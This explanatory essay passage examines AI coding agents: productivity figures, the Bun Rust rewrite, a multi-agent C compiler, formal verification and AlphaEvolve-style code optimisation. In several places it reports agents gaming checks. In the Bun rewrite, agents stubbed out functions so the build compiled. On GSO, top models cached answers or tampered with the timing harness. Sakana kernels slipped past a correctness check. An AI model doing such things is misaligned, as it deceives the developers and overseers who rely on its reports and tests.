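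Programming capacity includes keeping software working, since more code doesn't help if it keeps breaking. Bennett cites figures from CircleCI, a company that tests and deploys other companies' software. In its 2026 report, most teams had increased their overall throughput little or not at all. Only 70.8% of attempts to add changes to a main program succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years, and repairs took 13% longer than the year before. AI isn't necessarily the cause.

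Which number one picks decides how the new tools compare with Kurzweil's six-year doubling. About three and a half years passed between the launch of GitHub's autocomplete tool in June 2022 and the end of 2025. A 2.8-fold gain over that period is a doubling every 2.4 years, which is much faster than Kurzweil's rate. A 1.3-fold gain is a doubling every nine years or so, which is slower. (Both leave out any progress that programmers would have made without AI.)

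A one-off gain would not change the critics' forecast much anyway. The tools would have to keep improving to bring the date much closer. In the earlier example, a job that would take 1,000 years at today's output takes 79 years if output grows by 5% a year. Making everyone 1.46 times as productive from the start reduces that to 71 years.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that programmers' gains from AI tools came mostly from better models rather than practice, and they have some evidence for this. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on commits settled down over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply in November when the better Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. Another study, by He and colleagues, found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use, but could not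 separate practice from better models. Its test for the effect of a new model found as large an effect in August 2025, when no model came out, as for the real releases. If practice is the main cause, the gains will level off once everybody has learned to use the tools.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Averages can hide what the best tools do under the best conditions. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, a popular toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, by himself in a year. By 2026, Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, not counting comments. In Zig, programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves when the program has finished with it, and mistakes in doing so kept making Bun crash. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having AI translate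 the whole program into Rust in eleven days, an average of almost 49,000 lines a day.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in the translation, and another corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning. At its fastest, the system produced 1,300 lines a minute.

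None of this code worked at first. When Sumner split the program into about a hundred parts, the compiler found around 16,000 errors. The agents worked through these, then ran Bun's tests and fixed the failures. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner was busy throughout, mostly correcting the process rather than the code. A couple of minutes into the main translation, the agents began undoing one another's work, and he had to forbid the commands that caused this. When he asked them to get everything to compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

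Gergely Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the cost at $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year by hand, during which they could not have improved Bun otherwise. On that estimate, AI did it about 33 times as fast. Sumner isn't a neutral judge, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he was using one of its models before the model's release. But the result is public and in use. According to Willison (2026), Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Prisma, an outside company, put it into service the same month. Prisma reported that its database connections no longer got stuck because of an earlier fault.

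The Bun team released the new version to everyone in August as *Bun 1.4* (2026), along with many new features. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) followed two weeks later and fixed 202 issues. Some of those issues may be older than the translation, so the number doesn't count only the AI's mistakes.

Translating a program is much easier than designing one, so comparing 49,000 lines a day with Brooks's few thousand a year is misleading. Sumner estimates that engineers doing the job by hand would produce about 178,000 lines each per year, roughly sixty times Brooks's highest rate. Modern tools account for some of that difference, but most of it surely comes from the easier task.

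The old program already defined what Bun should do in each situation, which is the essential part of the difficulty. Sumner also kept its structure, asking for Rust that looked like a direct conversion of the Zig. That structure determined how the files fit together, so the agents could work on separate files at the same time. Bun's test suite also gave them an unusually good way to find mistakes. It makes about a million checks and is written in a third language, so it worked on both versions. A programmer inventing something new has to write the tests too, and may find out halfway through that they test for the wrong thing.

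Bennett describes a less successful project at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used agents to write and review its own version of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. The first public release could not run the basic example application and had serious security problems. Its builders had picked features one at a time and copied the tests for those, so they left out some tests that the original developers had added over the years, including one that checked whether a security feature failed safely. The agents could therefore pass every test they had without reproducing everything the original program did.

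Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Orosz quotes, thought no engineer could have matched the Bun translation for the money. He said it confirmed his view that the model was best at hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions (ways to score success). Companies have a lot of old code to move to newer languages, so AI could speed up this work enormously. But there is no working AGI to translate, and no test suite for one.

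### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons measure how well AI does on tasks for which it has no earlier version to copy. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. It then works out how the AI systems' success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

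| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected an error that had raised the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In the January table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that the length of task models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. Even that rate is about seventeen times as fast as Kurzweil's.

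METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable. Its suite contains few tasks that take a person more than a day, so a handful of successes or failures can change a strong model's result substantially. METR published a result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider it robust. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore means that a model is near the limit of what the suite can measure, but gives little indication of how far its abilities extend.

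A time horizon also doesn't measure output. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, an AI succeeds at it half the time, and checking the AI's work takes an hour. Trying the AI first then takes an average of 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 hours of the person's time, which saves a quarter. If checking takes two hours, trying the AI first saves nothing. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can score most of them, so checking takes little effort. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, developers had to meet the unwritten standards of a large project. A model with a horizon of an hour did not save them time, although it might have helped people outside the project.

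Nevertheless, the trend is hard to reconcile with a fixed human limit. In three years, models went from completing tasks that take a person a few minutes to completing tasks that take two working days. Agents that can manage longer tasks need fewer people to divide up the work, so they can do some of the planning and testing that autocomplete left to programmers.

### How much of the code AI writes

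AI companies often measure their progress by the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By early 2026 Google put the figure at about half. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

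Outsiders can see much less AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of it in 17% of recent pull requests in public code from 224 organisations working on AI. That is a minimum, because developers can easily use AI without leaving a trace.

An 80% share could mean that Anthropic now produces five times as much code as before, or that it produces no more than before. Output would be five times as high if the company's engineers still wrote as much code by hand as they used to, and unchanged if they now wrote only a fifth as much.

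The company that He and colleagues studied shows how large the difference can be. By April 2026 it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. If developers had still opened as many pull requests without AI as before, the total would have risen tenfold, but the average developer opened only about twice as many. The number made without AI must have fallen by roughly four fifths, so agents replaced most of the work that developers would otherwise have done themselves.

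## Whether people can read and maintain machine-written code

The critics' fourth premise, that nobody would be able to read or maintain machine-written code, matters more as agents write more code. Reading a program can mean following each instruction or understanding the design, which also requires knowing what each part is for and what else might break if it changes. Suppose a payment program contains the line "if attempts > 3, wait 20 seconds". Anyone can read that, but only someone who knows that the bank locks out customers who retry within 20 seconds can tell that changing 20 to 10 is unsafe. Hillis could read every line of his evolved sorting programs without knowing why they worked.

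Coding agents mostly write ordinary languages such as Python and Rust, so people can read their code line by line. Some people have designed "AI-first" languages, but Andrea Griffiths of GitHub had seen none with meaningful adoption, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve*. The critics' prediction is wrong about language models, which learned to program from code that people wrote, though it was reasonable for code produced by random changes. It is harder to judge whether anyone understands the design of a large program that agents wrote.

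### A compiler by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes a good test case. Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file. A fresh session then started with no memory of the last one, so the design had to be recorded in the code and in the detailed notes Carlini told the agents to keep on the project and its progress.

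The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. This cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three processor families. It can also compile the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler cannot fully replace GCC, the widely used free compiler. To start up on x86 processors, Linux needs 16-bit code no bigger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler could only produce a version of more than 60 kilobytes, so it relies on GCC for that step. It also failed to build some projects. Even with all its optimisations on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off.

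Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic tests to stop them from merging such changes. He then tried hard to get the agents to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes still frequently broke working code. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Although every line of the program was readable, within about two weeks it had become like the old code Lanier complained about, which nobody dares to touch.

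But those limits had been moving quickly. When Carlini gave earlier models the same task, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The size of program that agents can keep working therefore seems to grow with each new model.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, read the code and its history. He reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the code follows a classic compiler structure, has parts that LLVM developers would recognise immediately, and includes impressive design documents for the main subsystems. He compares it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. So at least one outsider could understand the design, apparently without much trouble.

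However, Lattner is one of the world's leading experts on compilers, and the agents had reproduced a design he already knew. If agents built an AGI on new principles, people reading its code would have no textbook to compare it with. Lattner also thought that several design choices were made to pass the tests rather than to solve the general problem. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and its list of reported bugs seemed to confirm this. He wondered who would maintain all the software that AI makes easy to write.

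### Complexity builds up

Carlini's compiler is one project, and he was deliberately pushing the agents to their limits. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It tracked changes in both groups between January 2024 and August 2025, dating each adoption by when a file of instructions for Cursor first appeared in the project.

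| Measure | Average change after adoption | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | no |
| Lines added | +28.6% | yes |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% | yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | no |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | yes |

The average for lines added doesn't show how brief the increase was. Projects added several times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. The complexity score is meant to measure how hard code is to follow. It rises with each branch or loop, and rises more when one is inside another.

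Much of the increase in complexity arose because Cursor users wrote a lot more code, and a bigger program has more branches. After allowing for a project's size and pace, He and colleagues found no effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The complexity score was designed for code that people write, and it might not measure equally well how hard AI's code is to work with.

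To test whether this complexity slowed the projects down, they estimated how the number of lines added in a month depends on the complexity of the code the month before. They found that

lines added ∝ complexity^(−0.718),

so doubling the complexity multiplies output by 2^(−0.718) = 0.61, a fall of 39%. (They give a fall of 64.5%, but that is the size of the gain from halving the complexity.) By the same formula, the 41.6% increase that they observed would cut output by about 22%.

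That effect is real, but it is too small to explain why the gain disappeared, since adopting Cursor multiplies output by 2.8 in the same model. He and colleagues also doubt that complexity is the whole explanation. They suspect that many developers were excited by the tool, then became frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their instructions to Cursor, which fits this explanation, though those may simply have been busy months.

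The study's evidence that AI makes code harder to maintain is therefore stronger than its evidence that maintenance cancels out the benefit. It also covers early agents and mostly small projects, half with three or fewer contributors. The software company that set out to double its output used later tools, and its gains grew with use instead of fading.

In *Failing Faster*, Dave Thomas, who co-wrote the well-known software development book *The Pragmatic Programmer*, describes his own experience of this problem. He had been writing a drawing language by hand for about eight years, and it no longer built with recent tools. Claude got it running again and within an hour had combined the best parts of two versions. Thomas spent the first week adding features and found it intoxicating. In the second week each feature took longer, and fixing one thing broke another, and fixing that broke the first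 again.

When Thomas read through the code, he found duplication, local fixes for global problems and many special cases. He had seen code like this as a consultant, in teams that had taken eighteen months or more to reach that state. With AI, he had reached it in eighteen hours over five evenings. He had been reviewing the changes all along, so he had presumably found each one acceptable at the time. He blamed himself, not the AI, for neglecting to tidy up. This is only one hobby project, but it shows how somebody can read the changes and still lose control of the design.

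### What developers learn when AI writes the code

Programmers usually come to understand a program by writing it and fixing their mistakes. If AI does both, they may never acquire the knowledge they need to check its work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic with 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete answer to either task. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

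The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, a slightly wider gap. The developers with AI weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on questions about finding bugs, a skill maintainers need. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

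The developers used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How they used AI | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
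| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had AI write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are very small, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. Still, the top two rows suggest that people can let AI write the code and understand it afterwards if they ask questions about it. Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which does little to encourage questions.

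The writer Tom Smykowski objected that the trial measures how people learn something new, not how AI affects programmers in general (InfoQ, 2026). That is true, but much of what agents write is new to the people who have to maintain it. A more serious limitation is that the trial used a chat assistant and quizzed people straight afterwards, so it can't show what happens to developers who supervise agents for months. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people don't need to write detailed questions, but they did not test this.

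### Explanations, tests and rewrites

The simplest answer from defenders of machine-written code is that agents can read the code and explain it to people. Claude revived Thomas's old project, though it later helped make a mess of the new version, and Carlini had one agent criticise the compiler's design while another maintained the documentation. An explanation can be wrong, and people who are bad at finding bugs are also less likely to notice the error. But a claim about code is easier to check than a model's account of its own thinking. If an agent says that a function never returns a negative number, a programmer can look for an input that makes it return one.

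Tests let people rely on code without reading it, but tests can miss errors. Suppose an agent writes a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The program is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it could pass 199 tests, one for each year. It is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

People usually can't test a program on every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. Hillis needed only 65,536 checks to prove that a sorting network worked, but most programs would need far more.

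Tests also guide what agents build. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback, and warned that if the tests are not nearly perfect, Claude will solve the wrong problem. When his agents got stuck compiling Linux, he had GCC compile most of the files and the agents' new compiler the rest. If the result failed to run, the new compiler had miscompiled at least one of its files, and the agents could narrow down which by giving some of them back to GCC. This worked because GCC could already compile Linux correctly, whereas the first AGI project will have no working AGI to compare against.

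A more radical answer is to replace bad code instead of maintaining it. The eleven-day translation of Bun suggests that agents could rewrite a large program many times for what one rewrite by hand used to cost. If so, it matters less that code decays quickly. But the builders must still know what the new version should do, and if the only complete description is the old code, the agents have to work from that bad code.

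### Proofs instead of trust

Formal verification goes further than testing by having a computer check a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. In the leap year example, the specification would state the full rule, and a verifier would reject the program that checks only divisibility by four, even if nobody had thought to test the year 1900.

Proofs of this kind have traditionally taken experts a lot of work, and language models might now do much of that work. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language built around this idea. It works like this:

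1. The programmer writes a specification of what each part of the program must do.
2. An ordinary translator turns it into empty functions with formal conditions attached.
3. A language model fills in the functions and writes proofs that they meet the conditions.
4. A verifier checks the proofs. If any fail, the model receives the complaints and tries again.
5. Once everything passes, a conventional compiler for the language Dafny produces the finished program.

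The designers say that people almost never need to read the code in the middle and can discard it and regenerate it from the specification at any time. This is a good reply to the fourth premise, because a bad proof fails the check however strange the code is and whatever the model was doing when it wrote it. People still have to trust the verifier and the compiler, but those are fixed programs that many users share.

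People still have to read the specification, and it can be wrong. If its author also believes that every fourth year is a leap year, the verifier will approve the faulty program. Specifications can also leave out something that seems too obvious to mention. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Fred Brooks would have called this essential difficulty, which the proof has moved into the specification without removing it.

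*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, a column in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, raises a theoretical objection. It cites proofs that even simple versions of generating a correct program from a formal specification are PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that any method that always solves such problems needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the specification. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a specification of n symbols, 100 symbols would require about 10³⁰ steps. The column argues that writing the specification in English doesn't help, because English can express everything a formal language can and is also ambiguous.

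If the general belief is right, this rules out a fast method that works for every specification. It implies little about the specifications people write, most of which are far from the worst case. The same theorems apply to human programmers, who still manage to write programs. Djinnlang also doesn't need a model that always succeeds, since the verifier catches the failures. The theorems do mean that Djinnlang will fail on some specifications, and nobody can tell in advance exactly which.

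In an AGI project, verification suits clearly defined parts, such as a routine that multiplies matrices or software that divides work among chips. A proof could show that the training procedure does the calculation its designers intended, but not that the resulting weights are intelligent or safe, because nobody has written a specification of intelligence or safety.

### Machine code without source code

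All this assumes that agents will keep writing source code. Elon Musk expects them to stop. He told a meeting at his company xAI that AI would eventually make programming languages and compilers unnecessary, according to Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026). Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?* quotes him as saying that people won't bother with coding by the end of the year, because "The AI will just create the binary directly" (a binary is a file of machine instructions). Ross reports in *Coding Doesn't Die. It Evolves* that Musk added that AI could make a much more efficient binary than any compiler can.

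If Musk is right, the critics' prediction of unreadable code will come true, even by the easier test of reading line by line. His deadline, the end of 2026, has not quite passed, but the published experiments do not suggest that the change is close.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to turn 20 short C routines, such as matrix multiplication and image rotation, into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in about 28% of attempts for x86 processors and 35% for ARM, whose instructions are simpler. Most failures were basic mistakes, such as using instructions that don't exist. The models date from 2024, and current ones would surely do much better. Zhang and colleagues are optimistic about using language models as compilers.

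Even a model that translates each routine correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting a program with a thousand routines entirely right. Testing and retrying helps. *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly tests and improves its assembly code, and sometimes matches or beats a compiler's output. But the paper also reports that even the best of the existing models tested on 151 programs had serious trouble producing correct code. *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey from January 2026, still calls correctness the most critical challenge and the gap between language models and traditional compilers significant.

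Some researchers make up for this by combining the model with conventional tools. *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that translates finished programs from one kind of processor to another. Because models make mistakes when they translate assembly directly, the system has the model first explain what the code does and then translate it. The system still relies on a compiler, GCC, and a program-analysis tool, angr, to check the result, and the model fixes what they reject.

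Another reply is that generating binaries directly would solve a problem nobody has. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* points out that compilers already produce binaries in milliseconds, and produce the same one every time. The post also describes how programmers refused to touch an early compiler that Grace Hopper built in the 1950s, because they thought computers could only do arithmetic. Musk's supporters might say that programmers are repeating that mistake, but programmers came to trust compilers largely because compilers are predictable. Someone who understands the source code can rely on the compiler to carry it out, whereas a language model may turn the same request into a different program the next time.

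Years before Musk's remark, Lattner's company, Modular, had argued that few people want to read, review and validate machine code, and that programming languages let people tell one another, as well as the computer, what a program should do. Modular was promoting its own language, Mojo, at the time, but the argument doesn't depend on which language people use.

Machines can also check source code for mistakes. *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) asks whether readers would trust an important system that AI had written directly in machine code, or in C. It favors languages with strict type systems, because their compilers reject whole categories of error before a program runs. Bun's developers moved to Rust for much the same reason. An agent that skipped source code would lose these checks and need another way to find mistakes.

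If people ever had to change a program they had only as a binary, AI could help turn it back into readable source code, a process called decompilation. Compilers normally discard comments and most names, so a decompiler has to guess at them, and its output may read well but behave differently from the original. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) describes how compiling and running the recovered code can expose such errors, which a model then tries to correct. Maintainers would then have source code again, but not the original programmer's reasons for writing it that way.

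## Whether machine-written code is inefficient

Musk's prediction that AI will make more efficient binaries than any compiler contradicts the critics' fifth premise, that machine-written code wastes computing power. Bloat supports the premise, at least for older kinds of evolved code, and so do the slow programs produced by the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote. But most code is tested only for whether it works, not for how fast it runs. Code produced by a search that times every version and selects for speed could be much more efficient.

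### Agents that speed up real programs

Slow code from agents would matter less if they could speed it up on request. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do this with code from real projects. Each of its 102 tasks is based on a past change in which an expert made a popular open-source program substantially faster. The agent gets the program as it was before the change and a test that times a typical job, such as generating text with a small language model. It has three hours to make the job faster. It succeeds if the outputs are still correct and the program runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's version.

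Each task has several timing tests, and GSO averages their speedups with the harmonic mean, which can reveal a slowdown that the geometric mean would hide. Suppose an agent makes one job 1,000 times as fast and another ten times slower. If each job used to take one second, the two together now take 10.001 seconds instead of two. The harmonic mean of the speedups, 2 / (1/1,000 + 1/0.1), is about 0.2, which correctly shows a fivefold slowdown. The geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.1 is 10, which would suggest a tenfold speedup.

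Agents did badly at first. In 2025, every model that Shetty and colleagues tested matched the experts on fewer than 5% of the tasks at the first attempt. The best, Claude 4.0, kept the program correct 70% of the time, so most of its failures were correct programs that ran too slowly. Given ten attempts, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 21% of the tasks that involved only Python but on just 4% of those that involved lower-level languages such as C. Even with a description of what the expert had done, it succeeded on only 5.7% of the tasks at the first attempt. Agents often made superficial changes, such as altering compiler settings, or worked on the wrong part of the program. In another benchmark, SWE-Perf, agents are given the functions to speed up, according to *SWE-fficiency* (2025).

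Later models do much better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists first-attempt scores of 7% for Claude Opus 4, 28% for Claude Opus 4.5, 40% for GPT-5.5 and 44% for Claude Opus 4.7. GSO (2025), a winter update from the benchmark's developers, reports that earlier models often patched symptoms or stuck with their first approach, while the newest at the time explored more.

Some of the improvement may not be real. The agents' instructions, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, prohibit tuning the program to the test's particular inputs. But GSO's developers report on its leaderboard that top models sometimes make deceptive changes, such as storing answers for reuse or interfering with the software that runs the test. The developers have had a detector for such changes since November 2025, and they publish adjusted scores alongside the originals. It is unclear from Stanford's list which scores it uses.

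Even at face value, 44% means that the best agent on the list usually fell short of the expert on its first attempt. But the experts set a high standard, because each task exists only where one of them found a large improvement. Human programmers also leave a lot of waste in their code. The slow versions came from real projects, including widely used ones such as Pandas, a library for handling tables of data.

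### Searching for speed

Searching through many versions of a program can produce faster code than a single attempt, because the search times each version and builds on the fast ones. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to assemble short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. Some were faster than the routines programmers had written, and LLVM added them to its standard library for C++.

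AlphaEvolve can work on longer programs, and in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and gives it one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
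3. It puts them into a prompt for a language model, along with their scores and any background the user has provided.
4. The model proposes an edit, consisting of pieces of code to remove and the code to put in their place.
5. AlphaEvolve makes the edit and runs the evaluator. It can start with easy tests and go on to harder ones only if the new version does well.
6. It saves the new version with its scores, and the next round draws on the enlarged database.

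The database favours the best programs but also keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one design, as happened with Hillis's first sorting networks. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they made the model start from the same original program every time. Using only a small language model also gave worse results, so both the evolution and the quality of the model matter.

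An earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from its language model. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so each test can take much longer. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At that rate, a thousand computers would take a little over eight days to test two thousand candidates. Hillis's 328 million candidates would have taken the same computers about 3,700 years.

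One of AlphaEvolve's first useful results was a rule that helps to decide which of Google's computers should run each job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if most of its processors are idle, so poor choices strand resources. The rule gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. Other things being equal, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs half of the free processing power and half of the free memory on machine A. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B, it needs half of the processing power but only a tenth of the memory, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The job therefore goes to A. On B, it would have left a lot of memory with too little processing power to make use of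 it.

Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it in all its data centres. Later measurements showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The percentage is small, but Google's computing resources are very large, and the new rule replaced one already in use across the company.

### What a faster kernel saves

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Google's Gemini models by improving a kernel that multiplies matrices. A kernel is a small, heavily used routine that runs on an AI chip. This one divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for choosing tiles, so its edits could not alter the mathematical operation. The researchers collected matrix sizes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search, and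 kept the other half for a final test.

Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule gave an average speedup of 23% over the experts' rule and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. From these two figures one can work out roughly how much of the training time the kernel took. Call that share f. If the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast, it needs 1/1.23 of its old time, so

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01,

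f = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%.

The paper doesn't define "speedup". If it means that the kernel takes 23% less time, then 0.23f = 0.01, where f is the kernel's share of training time, and f is about 4.3%. The 1% is presumably rounded as well, so a more precise figure than "roughly 5%" isn't justified. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%, a ceiling like the one Brooks described for tools.

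The search also saved engineers' time. It took days, compared with several months by hand according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

Some of AlphaEvolve's other early results were less useful. For example, it found unnecessary bits in a circuit for Google's AI chips. The chip designers confirmed that removing them was safe, but another design tool independently caught the same problem at a later stage.

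### Whether fast code stays readable

Google DeepMind claims that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule has the advantages of "human-readable code". Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it worked better and because engineers can interpret it, debug it and predict its behaviour. The formula is indeed interpretable. Its first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, and its last two penalise an uneven use of resources. The reason for weighting all four equally is less obvious, but an engineer can change the weights and see what happens.

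Work on compilers offers a similar comparison. A compiler can copy a short function into each place that uses it, and its choices about when to do so affect the size of the finished program. According to slides on LLVM's website (2025), AlphaEvolve's rule for these choices shrank more than ten programs by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for a neural network. The presenters describe the rule as clean C++ that needs little manual work before developers can use it.

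Searches at a lower level can produce less readable results. AlphaEvolve made one kernel 32% faster by editing compiler-generated intermediate code, which developers don't normally edit. Experts then had to confirm that the new version was correct for every possible input. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, called one of AlphaEvolve's later circuit designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chips.

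### Larger gains from slower code

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to discard from a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had taken people months. It also made Google's Spanner database write 20% less data to storage for the same amount of new data. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, made some of its models about four times as fast.

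Google and its customers reported these gains themselves, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the system fails. AlphaEvolve also still needs people. According to InfoQ (2026), the software company JetBrains says its engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

Slow starting code may partly explain the largest speedups, and it also affects a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It also reports that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

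Anthropic designed the test, ran it on its own models and published the results, so outsiders have to take the numbers on trust. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speedup for real training, because the figure depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Karpathy's microgpt, which he wrote to be short and clear, could be made about 250 times faster. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, since they started from the same code. The comparison with people is less exact, because someone who worked for a week would presumably get well past 4 times, and Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude worked.

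### Speedups that are not real

The main objection to all these results is that a search finds whatever raises the score, including mistakes in the measurement. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. But Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that some of them proved bogus when a Twitter user examined them. A flaw in Sakana's evaluation code had let them avoid the correctness check.

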